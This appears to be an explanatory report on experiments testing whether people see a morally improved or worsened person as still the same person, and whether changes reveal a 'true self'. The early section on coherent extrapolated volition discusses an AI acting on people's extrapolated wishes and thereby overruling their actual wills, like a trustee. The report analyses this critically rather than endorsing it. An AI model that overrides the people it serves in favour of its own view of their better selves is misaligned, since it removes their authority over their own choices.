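# Do people regard a morally improved version of themselves as still themselves?

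## Two questions about a better you

Philosophers who study personal identity ask what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another, including when their character has changed. For about twenty years, psychologists and philosophers have also run experiments in which they describe a change to ordinary people and ask whether the person who changed is still the same. The answers depend heavily on moral character, usually more than on memory. In several studies, though not all, people see moral improvement as less of a break in identity than moral decline.

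Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, goes to bed a miser and gets up generous. We can ask whether the generous man is still Scrooge, and whether his wishes count as the miser's own. These are different questions. Suppose a banker held Scrooge's money on Christmas Eve and somehow knew what Scrooge would want by morning. The banker gives the money to the poor that night and says he was only carrying out Scrooge's wishes. Someone could be sure that Scrooge is the same man before and after, and still think the banker stole from him.

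### What "still himself" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry gives the example of pointing to a child in an old class photograph and saying "That's me." The child and the adult differ in size, knowledge and nearly everything else, but if the claim is true, they are one individual, not two. Philosophers call this numerical identity because it concerns how many individuals there are.

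Two things can be similar, or alike in their qualities, without being numerically identical, and one thing can remain numerically identical when its qualities change. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, a review of the experiments by Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Likewise, twins are two people even if nobody can tell them apart.

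In ordinary speech, people use "the same person" for both ideas. A friend who says that Scrooge has been "a different person" since Christmas normally means that he has become a different sort of man, which can be true only if Scrooge still exists. People also switch between the two ideas without noticing. Urminsky and Bartels describe someone with an elderly relative in cognitive decline who can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" and feel no inconsistency. Researchers disagree about which idea participants have in mind when they answer.

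Another everyday idea is the true self, meaning what a person is deep down, whatever he does or feels on the surface. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman introduce it in *The True Self* with the example of Scrooge. Both the miser and the later humanitarian are Scrooge, but readers tend to conclude that he discovered his true nature when he became a humanitarian. Similarly, an addict may want the drug and also want to stay sober. Both desires are his, but people tend to regard one as more authentically his.

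A person can seem closer to their true self while becoming less like they were before. The generous Scrooge is about as unlike the miser as he could be, yet readers can still think he has moved closer to who he really was. If he actually had, that would support the claim that the generous man's wishes had belonged to Scrooge all along. Some psychologists, including Carl Rogers, have held that people really have a true self. Strohminger and colleagues treat it as a belief that ordinary people share, and The Psychologist quotes them as writing that the notion of authentic parts that can stay hidden indefinitely "borders on the superstitious."

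### Locke and memory

The experimenters set out to test a view that goes back to John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* entry explains that in 1694 Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places, and that he held a person reaches as far back as his consciousness of past actions and thoughts. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with all its princely thoughts, the person in that body would be the prince. Locke cared about this because he thought only the person who did a deed could deserve reward or punishment for it. Many readers have taken him to mean that you are whoever had the experiences you remember, though scholars still argue over whether he did. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the story of a general who remembers capturing a standard as a young officer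 but has forgotten a flogging at school that the officer remembered. On the memory view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. But the same view implies that he is not the boy, because he does not remember being flogged. Shoemaker and Tobia (2018), in *Personal Identity*, set out the usual repair, which is to let identity run along overlapping chains of connections and to count beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits as links along with memories.

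On the simple memory view, Scrooge is the man who lived through Christmas Eve because he remembers it, and his change of heart is irrelevant. On the repaired view, a large change of character removes some of the links, but it removes as many when a man gets worse as when he gets better. Experimenters can test both predictions. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) treated memory as the traditional candidate for what preserves identity and compared it with moral traits. They said explicitly that they aimed to describe what ordinary people think, not to settle the metaphysics.

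### Why it matters whose wishes they are

The question about wishes bears on Yudkowsky's proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were." Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a small-scale example in which a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring him the lemonade because he would want it if he had looked.

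The proposal claims that the AI would be following your will, which is a stronger claim than that the result would be good for you. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares AI systems with two kinds of political representative: a delegate, who does what the voters ask, and a trustee, who does what she judges best for them. A trustee can admit that she is going against the voters' wishes. An AI that followed extrapolated volition would often behave like a trustee, but its designers would say that it was doing what you want. *Position* (2026), which favors a different target for AI, describes the idea as "volitional all the way down," since the test of a right answer is still what people would want.

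In the lemonade case, the friend who has looked in the refrigerator is still the same person in every sense that matters. Becoming "more the people we wished we were" is different because it includes a change of character. If the person with the better character would not be you, then his wishes are someone else's, and an AI that acted on them would be overruling you in favour of a stranger, however admirable. So the claim that these wishes are your own will requires at least that a morally improved you is still you.

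### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which different groups read versions of a short story that differ in one feature, then answer the same question. A good introductory example is *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015). Gage was a railway foreman in Vermont who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848. By the usual account, parts of which historians doubt, he became so coarse and disagreeable that his friends called him "no longer Gage." Philosophers have often used the case to show that a big enough change seems to end a person's identity. Tobia noticed that Gage had also changed for the worse, and that nobody had tested whether the size of the change or its direction made him seem like a different person.

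Tobia recruited 140 people online and randomly assigned them to read one of two stories. In one, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people, and after the accident the man is extremely cruel and enjoys harming them. The other story only swaps "kind" and "cruel", so the change is about the same size but in the opposite direction. Participants then read about a disagreement between two characters, Art and Bart. Art thinks that Phineas has changed in some respects but is still the same person. Bart thinks that Phineas no longer exists and that the man after the accident is someone else. Tobia worded the disagreement this way to steer people towards numerical identity and away from mere similarity. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

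The average was 2.61 among those who read about an improvement and 3.26 among those who read about a decline. Because the stories were assigned at random, the story, rather than the sort of people in each group, would explain a difference too large to be chance. If the direction of the change made no difference, a gap this big would turn up about three times in a hundred.

People's answers varied a good deal within each group, and the 0.65-point difference has to be judged against that variation. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers around the average, was 1.67 in the improvement group and 1.91 in the decline group, or about 1.79 for the two together. Dividing 0.65 by 1.79 gives an effect size, d, of 0.36. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve and one participant is drawn at random from each group,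 the one who read about the improvement will be more inclined to say "same person" about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

Both averages lie below 4, the middle of the scale, so neither group, on the whole, sided with Bart. Tobia found that people are somewhat less sure that a man who turns cruel is still the same man than they are about one who turns kind. This doesn't show that they think the man who turns cruel has ceased to exist. For the question about a better you, the side of the midpoint on which the averages fall matters at least as much as the gap between them.

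The endpoint labels also need checking in each study. In one experiment, Strohminger and Nichols asked participants how much they agreed that a brain-transplant patient "is still Jim," from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 marked as neutral. In another, they used a slider from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now"). The slider fits similarity, which comes in degrees, better than numerical identity, which on the ordinary view does not. Even on Tobia's scale, a 3 could come from someone who thinks Phineas has partly survived or from someone who thinks, without being certain, that he has survived.

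### What the answers are evidence of

Shoemaker and Tobia point out that these experimenters study people as judges of identity, not as the things that have it. Their experiments show how people judge identity and what influences those judgments. Drawing conclusions about what identity is requires a further premise, for example that competent speakers' intuitions about it tend to be right, and philosophers disagree about such premises.

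Tobia's data fit both the view that the direction of change matters to real identity and the view that it doesn't. If it doesn't matter, his participants were responding to something irrelevant, and their intuitions about Gage deserve less trust. If it does matter, they may have been picking up a real feature of identity. But Tobia points out in *Gauging Personal Identity* that this view has awkward consequences, since the cruel man after the accident still seems to own Phineas's house and owe Phineas's taxes.

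Phineas and Jim are other people, whereas extrapolated volition concerns your own wishes. Tobia notes that he deals throughout with third parties' judgments and that the person who changes might judge differently. Everett and colleagues report that, so far, moral change carries much the same special weight whether people think about themselves, a friend or a stranger, and lacks it only for an enemy. They find this a little surprising, since people usually judge themselves by different standards from others, and they suggest that imagining oneself in a far-fetched story may not be much like thinking about oneself here and now. The answer could also depend on when someone is asked. The miser on Christmas Eve and the generous man on Christmas morning might disagree about whether they are the same person, and an AI that acted on extrapolated wishes would be dealing with the miser before he changes.

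### Being the same person and having authority

Even if everyone correctly judges the generous man to be Scrooge, identity alone does not give him authority over what happens to the miser's money. "Authority" here means the standing to settle what someone should do on that person's behalf. If the two are numerically the same person, that fact supports following the miser's wishes just as much as the generous man's. Favoring the generous man's wishes therefore requires another reason, such as his having better information or the fact that generosity is better than greed.

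Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman shows how easily the two questions get mixed. A young socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife's consent can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, because the man asking would be only "his corrupted later self." In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit suggests that she might feel bound to the young man as if he were a different person from her husband. But she could just as well think that she has been married to one man throughout and should hold him to his word, much as one keeps the car keys from a friend who has been drinking. In Tobia's experiment on this story, participants could agree with Art, who held that the two were the same person and the husband could therefore release her, or with Bart, who held that they were different people and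 he could not. Neither view fit a participant who thought that he was the same man and she was still bound.

A person's earlier wishes can also keep their authority after a change that people describe as the loss of that person. An advance directive is a set of instructions about medical care that someone writes for a time when she can no longer decide. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* includes the objection that if directives lapsed whenever patients were "no longer themselves," they would never apply. Questions about authority can also arise at a single point in time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what their users want, observes that if a person's preferences lie in several layers, it is unclear which layer to treat as authoritative.

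Yudkowsky treats a better-informed version of a friend as the same person, but in everyday dealings he does not let that version's wishes override the actual friend's. He writes that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. He did not think this rule applied unchanged to a superintelligent machine.

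## Experiments on which changes make someone a different person

Five experiments by Strohminger and Nichols are the main evidence that people don't judge identity by memory alone. On average, people consider moral character more important to identity than memory, so moral improvement would change the trait they consider most important.

### Moral character compared with memory and other traits

The simplest of the five experiments uses a story about a brain transplant. Jim, an accountant in the year 2049, survives a car accident because surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with new tissue. Strohminger and Nichols gave each of 148 Americans one of five endings. In one, Jim thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the others he has lost one thing: the ability to recognise objects, all his desires, all his memories from before the accident, or his conscience, so that he can't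 judge right from wrong and other people's suffering doesn't move him. Participants rated how much they disagreed that the patient "is still Jim" on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more disagreement. The averages were 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for lost object recognition, 3.7 for both lost desires and lost memories, and 4.8 for lost conscience, the only average on the "not Jim" side of the scale.

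When participants explained their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience volunteered that morality is what gives a person his identity, while only 34% of the amnesia group said the same of memory. One participant in the amnesia group reasoned that a Jim who had forgotten everything he ever learned would have a different character and would therefore be a different person.

Losing one's whole conscience may be a bigger loss than losing the ability to name a teapot, so a fair comparison needs many smaller changes. In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait and change nothing else, and rated 62 of them on the slider from 0% to 100% change. Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits such as shyness 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2% and perception 37.7%.

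These averages depend on which items the researchers chose. The memory list includes knowing how to ride a bike (20.4) and memories of commuting to work (21.7), which few people would much mind losing. Traumatic memories scored 65.5, higher than all but two of the twelve moral traits. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities, which is the same kind of deficit, scored 18.9. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity to the extent that they connect us to other people. They suggest that moral character matters for a related reason, because we use it to choose friends, partners and people to work with. Moral traits therefore score higher than memories on average, but the averages would be a poor guide to the memories people care about most.

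Two of the experiments use supernatural stories. In the first, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body with none of his original traits, and they rated which traits would come along. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral traits averaged 4.73, memories 4.21, desires 4.14, perception 2.36 and bodily traits 2.19. People who believed in souls and people who didn't ranked the categories in the same order. In the second, 118 people read that someone had been reincarnated and chose which trait in each pair was more likely to have survived. They chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral trait. The least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, was chosen in 58.5% of its trials, and the most popular non-moral trait, creativity, in 46.6%. Desirability alone doesn't explain these choices, because earlier ratings had put creativity and intelligence above wholesomeness and compassion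 for desirability. But the instructions said that the person's "true self" had survived, so the choices show which traits people consider part of the true self, not whether they would call the reincarnated person the same person.

In the fifth experiment, the closest to ordinary life, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. They rated how much each of 56 possible changes would alter his true self, from 0% (no impact) to 100% (complete alteration). Moral changes averaged 62.3%, personality 45.3%, basic abilities such as attention 38.1%, memory 36.1%, preferences 31.1% and perception 29.7%. Every moral change scored higher than every non-moral change. How unusual the changes are in an ageing friend didn't explain this result. Participants also estimated how common each change is and, if anything, gave rarer changes less weight.

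This priority of moral traits is called the moral self effect. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, repeated Strohminger and Nichols's work and extended it to compare morality with political ideology and religion. They call the replication successful. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public register of replication attempts, also lists it as successful and lists no other replication of Strohminger and Nichols.

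The effect is weaker for changes in moral beliefs than for changes in traits like cruelty. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked 103 adults how much they would change if a pill altered one of their beliefs, memories or preferences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 41 for moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as whether murder is wrong, 36 for memories, 35 for controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion, and 28 for preferences. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between shared and controversial moral beliefs was statistically significant, but the difference between shared moral beliefs and memories was not. In two further studies, the researchers traced the difference between shared and controversial moral beliefs to relationships. Participants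 expected that giving up a shared moral belief would alter a person's relationships, and those who expected this more strongly also saw more change in who the person was.

Children show much of the same pattern. In *Who am I?*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared 62 children aged 8 to 10 with two groups of adults, using five stick figures of increasing size as the children's answer scale. Both children and adults thought a pill would change a person more if it altered their belief about whether hitting is okay than their belief about whether a kind lie is okay. Both adult groups also thought that changing shared moral beliefs, such as the one about hitting, would change a person reliably more than changing memories, a difference the 2017 study had not shown. The children did not, because they gave memories more weight than adults did.

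### Change for the better compared with change for the worse

Strohminger and Nichols's experiment was not designed to compare improvement with decline, since Jim only ever loses parts of his mind. Tobia isolated the direction of change in the Gage experiment and found that people see less of a break in identity when Phineas turns kind than when he turns cruel. This is the direction-of-change effect. With about 70 people in each group, the study could not measure the size of the effect precisely, and the data are compatible with a d anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.7.

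Tobia finds the same pattern in *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with a mental disability, exceptionally intelligent until the effect wears off. One commentator describes the intelligent Charlie as the real Charlie, who had been suppressed until then. Another calls the later decline a moment of death. The two changes are about equally large, and Charlie ends up much as he began. If only dissimilarity mattered, readers should think that both changes made him a different person or that neither did. Tobia acknowledges that the example doesn't isolate moral change, because the improvement is in intelligence and the intelligent Charlie is also more selfish.

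The largest set of follow-up experiments concerns drugs. Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, ran six studies with 3,620 Americans, starting from the common remark that an addicted relative "is not the same person anymore." Participants answered four questions about how much a man, again called Jim, had changed as a person. Their answers were combined into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means a completely different person. Jim scored 74.4 when he became addicted and 65.1 when he recovered.

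That difference did not reliably recur. When the team used the same two stories in their second study, the scores were 66.7 and 66.4. They then repeated the first study with more people and got 70.9 and 67.4, a gap that could easily be chance. A likely reason is that Jim craved a drug and had trouble doing without it in the stories, but was never described as having become a worse man. From the third study on, the researchers wrote the moral change into the story by making Jim a more or less responsible person and a better or worse friend.

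After that change, the effect was more consistent. The team registered its predictions and analysis for the fourth study in advance. The study had 1,178 participants and used five characters, including a science teacher and a truck driver. Some characters became better people when they started a medicine and worse when they stopped it. Others became worse when they started a recreational drug and better when they stopped. In both cases, participants saw eight or nine points more change in characters who got worse than in those who got better. Starting or stopping made no difference in itself.

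Even so, a good drug had always gone with good conduct and a bad drug with bad conduct. The fifth study separated drug from conduct by letting either kind of drug make Jim better or worse. Jim averaged 71.3 when he became a good person and 76.3 when he became a bad one. (The article prints the same test statistic for this result and the next, which must be an error, but the averages and their spread support the stated p-value of .006.) Nearly all of the gap came from the recreational drug, with averages of 68.0 when it improved Jim and 77.0 when it made him worse. When the drug was a medicine, the direction of change made almost no difference (74.6 and 75.5). Earp and colleagues had not predicted this and suggest it may be an accident of sampling. It is still an awkward exception, because a medicine that makes someone better is the closest these studies come to deliberate moral improvement.

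Their sixth study asked whether it matters that the person wanted the change. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between an addict who is glad to crave his drug and one who wishes he didn't. In the story, a medication turned Jim into the sort of man he either had or had not wanted to become. When he had not wanted the change, he scored 83.0 if he got worse and 76.6 if he got better, with higher scores meaning a greater change. When he had wanted it, the scores were 75.5 and 76.0. So wanting to become worse made a decline look like a smaller change, but wanting to become better made almost no difference to how an improvement was seen. This counts against the hope that becoming "more the people we wished we were" will seem like less of a change to observers because of the wish.

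In a second experiment with beliefs, Heiphetz and colleagues compared changes for the better and for the worse. A hypothetical pill made someone who thought stealing was wrong think it was okay, or the reverse. The first 63 adults saw slightly more change in the person who had acquired the bad belief. Because the effect was so small, the researchers recruited more people, and it held up. On a five-point scale, the full sample of 170 adults gave an average of 3.57 for the change for the worse and 3.42 for the change for the better. The 27 children showed the opposite pattern, with averages of 3.46 for the worse and 3.63 for the better, but with so few children this could easily be chance. Adults also expected the change for the worse to have more effect on who would want to be the person's friend. People may see more change in identity because they expect friendships to change, but the statistics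 fit the reverse equally well.

| Experiment | Scale | Change for the better | Change for the worse | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia: Gage turns kind or cruel | 1–7 | 2.61 | 3.26 | 0.36 |
| Earp and colleagues: recovery or addiction | 0–100 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 0.45 |
| The same stories in the second study | 0–100 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 0.02 |
| The first study repeated | 0–100 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 0.19 |
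| Five characters, medicine | 0–100 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 0.40 |
| Five characters, recreational drug | 0–100 | 68.1 | 77.4 | 0.45 |
| Either drug, either direction | 0–100 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 0.23 |
| Wanted and unwanted changes together | 0–100 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 0.20 |
| Heiphetz and colleagues: adults, moral beliefs | 1–5 | 3.42 | 3.57 | 0.2 |

Higher numbers mean more change in every row, and where a paper gives no d for the comparison, it is calculated from the reported averages and spreads. Improvement is never rated as a bigger change than deterioration, and the difference between them ranges from nothing to slightly under a medium effect. The studies also differ on whether the improved man is rated the same person, which matters more for this report. In Tobia's experiment he is on the "same person" side of the midpoint, while in the studies by Earp and colleagues he is always well on the "different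 person" side. Tobia asked whether one man had ceased to exist and another had taken his place. Earp and colleagues asked, among other things, how much Jim had changed as a person, and someone can answer "a great deal" without doubting that he is still Jim. Some critics think that most answers in this field measure only similarity.

Strohminger and Nichols's item scores provide a rough further check. In the study of the old friend, the seven moral changes for the worse averaged about 65, and the seven for the better, counting becoming spiritual, averaged about 60. Much of that gap comes from two very bad changes, becoming racist (74.1) and becoming cruel (70.6). There is hardly any gap for the change that Scrooge went through, since a friend who had become generous scored 61.0 and one who had become selfish scored 63.1. Among the pills, improvements scored slightly higher. Pills that removed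 one of seven vices averaged about 62, and pills that removed one of five virtues averaged about 58. Participants rated curing psychopathy (73.6) as changing a person more than taking away empathy (64.3). Strohminger and Nichols did not match these changes for size, as Tobia did, so the scores can't refute him. But they do suggest that the size of a moral change can easily matter more than its direction.

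### Moral improvement compared with memory loss

Prinz and Nichols (2016), in *Diachronic identity and the moral self*, argue from a series of studies that keeping the same moral values matters more to ordinary judgments of identity over time than memory, agency or a coherent life story. According to Gomez-Lavin and Prinz (2019), in *Parole and the moral self*, participants in this research imagined that a head injury had changed a man's morals or wiped out his memory. They judged the moral change to be a loss of identity whether his values went from good to bad or from bad to good, but judged memory loss to have only a modest effect, well below the middle of the scale. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of the same research programme, reports that moral change in either direction also affected identity judgments more than a change in agency did.

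Prinz and Nichols compared each kind of moral change with memory loss, whereas Tobia compared moral improvement with moral decline and didn't ask about memory. Both results can hold if people see memory loss as the smallest break, moral improvement as a larger one and moral decline as the largest. The old-friend study found this order, with averages of 36 for changes in memory, about 60 for moral improvements and about 65 for moral declines. The memory changes in that study were mostly mild, such as becoming forgetful, so the exact distances mean little. Still, the average for improvement was much closer to that for decline than to that for memory, so people saw improvement as more than a slight break, even though they saw decline as a larger one.

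The findings still conflict on one point, which is where improvement falls on the scale. Prinz and Nichols's participants judged that an improved man had lost his identity, while Tobia's judged, on average, that an improved man was still the same man. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. In the studies that Gomez-Lavin and Prinz describe, participants were asked in everyday words to rate whether someone was the same person before and after. Tobia's participants had to side with Art or with Bart, and Bart's position was that Phineas had, in effect, died, which fewer people will accept. An experiment that put both questions to readers of the same story would show how much the wording matters.

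People also differ in how much weight they give to morality. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a questionnaire for psychopathic traits, within the normal range, give moral changes less priority over other mental changes, and some give them no priority. So the people with the most room for moral improvement may be among those least inclined to think it would make them someone else.

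### How far the stories resemble a real improvement

In most of these experiments, an iron rod, a pill or a transplant changes the person suddenly, and the person has no say in it. Participants may be reacting partly to how the change came about, and a man who reasons his way to better values over ten years might seem much more like the same person. Most of the relevant evidence points against this. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz report that the result for moral change held up even when the person had chosen new values for rational reasons. The old friend in Strohminger and Nichols's study had forty years to change, and his moral improvements still scored about 60.

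Gomez-Lavin and Prinz's own experiments use a familiar, gradual change. James Wilson is eight years into a ten-year sentence for vehicular manslaughter. In one version, he has decided that crime isn't worth the punishment but still identifies with his old values. In the other, his moral outlook has changed and he can no longer identify with them. Participants were more willing to grant parole to the man whose values had changed. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz take this as a sign that he seems less responsible for the crime because he is, to some degree, no longer the man who committed it. They may be right, but a parole board has a simpler reason to prefer him, because a man who doesn't want to offend poses less risk than one who is only afraid of prison. The story also never states that Wilson's new values are better, although most readers will have assumed it.

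The person who changes in these studies is nearly always a stranger rather than the participant. When Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young asked the same people about themselves and about a stranger called Chris, the answers hardly differed. For shared moral beliefs, the averages were 41 for oneself and 43 for Chris. But that study, too, used an imaginary pill. Nearly all the participants in these studies were Americans who took part online, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

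The experimenters also decide in advance what counts as better. Tobia's Phineas becomes "extremely kind," and people in the belief experiment come to think stealing is wrong. Hardly any participant will dispute that these are improvements. But a wiser version of a real person would probably agree with him about stealing already, and would differ from him on matters where he now thinks he is right. The 2017 study by Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young gives a small reason to think he would still recognise himself in that version, since people thought that changing a controversial moral belief would alter them less than changing a shared one. However, the researchers did not specify which way the belief about abortion changed, and they could not have called either direction an improvement without taking sides. If people see less of a break when they approve of the change, a person's opinion of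 his future values will affect whether he recognises himself in them. He may see an improvement as a decline, as Scrooge would have on Christmas Eve, when he thought generosity was humbug.

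## Experiments on the true self

Same-person judgments measure how large a break people see between a person before and after a change. In other experiments, participants judge whether the change brought out the person's true self, and they tend to think it did when they approve of the change.

Psychologists distinguish the true self from the self in general because people judge the two differently. The self in general includes everything about a person, even his worst habits, and people judge their own more generously than other people's. They overrate their own virtues and abilities, and they give other people's faults more weight than their merits. When people judge the true self, they give moral traits the most weight, and they judge both their own and other people's favourably. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) asked 803 Americans to rate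 how morally good and how morally bad a true self is, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the average person's true self favourably (71.8 for goodness and 27.2 for badness) and their own more favourably still (82.8 and 15.0).

### Changes for the better and changes for the worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran the three main studies on this belief. In the first, 130 people read about characters who had changed their behaviour. In one item, Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Participants chose what had caused the change: his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither. Other participants read the reverse, in which Omar went from respect to mistreatment. Each person judged four improvements, four declines and four neutral changes, such as a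 switch from one kind of computer to another.

Participants credited the true self with improvements more often than with declines. The partial eta squared was .39, meaning that the kind of change accounted for 39% of the variation in answers that the analysis did not attribute to other factors. That is a very large effect for social psychology, and Lee and Feldman suspected that it was an overestimate. They repeated the first two studies with 803 participants, and reviewers approved their plan before they collected any data. They found the effect again, but with a smaller partial eta squared of .20.

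Even the figure of .20 overstates the difference between good and bad changes, because it also reflects the neutral ones. Participants attributed 68% of the improvements, 54% of the declines and a little over a third of the neutral changes to the true self. Most of the effect therefore comes from the gap between moral and neutral changes. The gap between improvements and declines alone has a d of 0.44. (The article prints 0.62, which matches a formula for two separate groups, although here everyone judged both kinds of change.) Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, how far each character was now being true to the deepest aspects of his or her being. The averages were 6.81 after an improvement and 5.23 after a decline, for a d of about 0.9.

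People tend to see the true self as good, but they also attributed just over half of the declines to it. They did not see declines as notably more superficial than improvements. When Lee and Feldman asked separately how far each change reflected the surface self, improvements averaged 47.4 out of 100 and declines 47.6.

The effect also varies a good deal between stories. For changes involving alcoholism, 65% credited the true self with the improvement and 35% with the decline. For the treatment of ethnic minorities, the figures were 66% and 56%. There was no reliable difference for a romantic partner, as in the original study. For a boss, fewer people credited the true self with the improvement (44%) than with the decline (59%). Lee and Feldman don't discuss this reversal, and on the nine-point scale the boss story fits the general pattern, though only weakly.

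Each participant received one of two fixed sets of stories, and the gap between improvements and declines was more than twice as large in one set as in the other. One reviewer of the replication, whose comments appear in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* (Chambers, 2025), was surprised by this difference and suggested that the fixed sets might have caused it. Lee and Feldman had kept the sets fixed to stay close to the original study. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size in any one case is hard to predict.

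### Whose idea of good

Nearly everyone agrees on which changes in these stories are improvements. For their second study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe chose changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Four suited conservative values, such as going from unpatriotic to patriotic or from atheist to religious, and four suited liberal values, such as going from sexist to egalitarian or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. The 201 participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the new behaviour, and that the true self had then emerged.

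Liberals and conservatives each saw their own values in the character's true self. The stories described him as different from the reader in almost every way, so participants had little reason to assume that he shared their politics. The effect was small in the original study, with a partial eta squared of .04, but was .35 in the replication. Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent and left those people out of the comparison, but that can't fully explain the larger effect, because it was still .34 when they placed everyone on a seven-point political scale.

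On the replication's nine-point scale, liberals averaged 6.11 for the liberal changes and 4.89 for the conservative ones. Conservatives averaged 5.57 and 6.63. The two groups disagreed much more about the conservative changes than about the liberal ones, probably because some of the liberal changes are not very partisan. For example, a conservative can also welcome someone becoming generous instead of greedy or no longer vandalising abortion clinics, which were two of the liberal changes.

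The third study asked whether people locate the true self in a particular part of the mind. Some philosophers identify it with a person's considered judgments, while a tradition among novelists and poets identifies it with the urges and emotions that reflection holds back. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes how the study tested both ideas. One group read about a man who desires other men but believes, on reflection, that homosexuality is wrong. The other group read about a man who feels a strong distaste for homosexuality but believes, on reflection, that it is perfectly acceptable. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief was not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. Neither liberals nor conservatives consistently identified the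 true self with reflection or with feeling. Many participants put both the second man's belief and his distaste in his true self, so people don't always expect a true self to be free of conflict.

When a woman wants heroin and wishes she didn't, people say that the desire isn't part of her true self. A post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that they say so because the desire is for heroin, not because she rejects it. It would be too strong to say that a person's own attitude never matters, since in Earp and colleagues' experiment on wanted and unwanted changes, a decline looked smaller when the man had wanted it. But the third study supports the post's main point. One man in it had thought about homosexuality and rejected his desire for men, and liberals still did not count that considered belief as part of who he really was.

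Observers who disagree about what is good will therefore disagree about which possible future would bring out a person's true self. This matters for anyone who wants to give that self authority. The person's own view counts for something, but these experiments can't show how much, because the participants always judged someone else.

### Happiness, values, will and blame

If people assume that everyone has a good true self, it should affect what else they say about a person. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe used this assumption to explain four earlier findings in which moral approval had changed judgments that seem to have little to do with morality. They repeated each experiment and added a question about the true self.

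An experiment with 54 students tested judgments about what a person values. In one story, another Jim lives in a racist culture and believes in racial discrimination, but sometimes feels drawn towards treating people equally and acts on the feeling. He wishes he could stop. In the reversed story, Jim believes in equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. Philosophers usually hold that a person values only what he endorses on reflection, and on that view neither Jim values what he is drawn to. The students were more willing to say that the first Jim "actually values" equality than that the second "actually values" discrimination. The averages were 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). Students also thought that Jim's true self was drawing him towards equality more than towards discrimination. This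 difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in what they thought he valued, but their ratings of his beliefs and feelings did not.

The other three findings follow a similar pattern:

- *Happiness.* Maria feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. On a seven-point scale, people agreed that characters like her were happy more when they lived good lives, such as caring for their children, than when they lived bad ones (6.25 against 5.21). They suspected that the characters with bad lives felt differently deep down.
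- *Weakness of will.* An assassin decides to quit and then kills for money anyway, or decides to carry on and then can't bring himself to kill. He goes against his own decision both times, but people saw much more weakness of will when he killed. In this experiment and a matching one about a robber, the averages on a nine-point scale were 5.73 for giving in to the bad motive and 2.74 for giving in to the good one.
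- *Praise and blame.* People blamed a man less for smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger than for doing it calmly. They praised a man about as much for giving away his jacket in uncontrollable sympathy as for doing it deliberately.

The true self only partly explains these findings. In the assassin and robber stories, true-self ratings accounted for less than half a point of the three-point gap. In the praise and blame experiment, the pattern to be explained was weak, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

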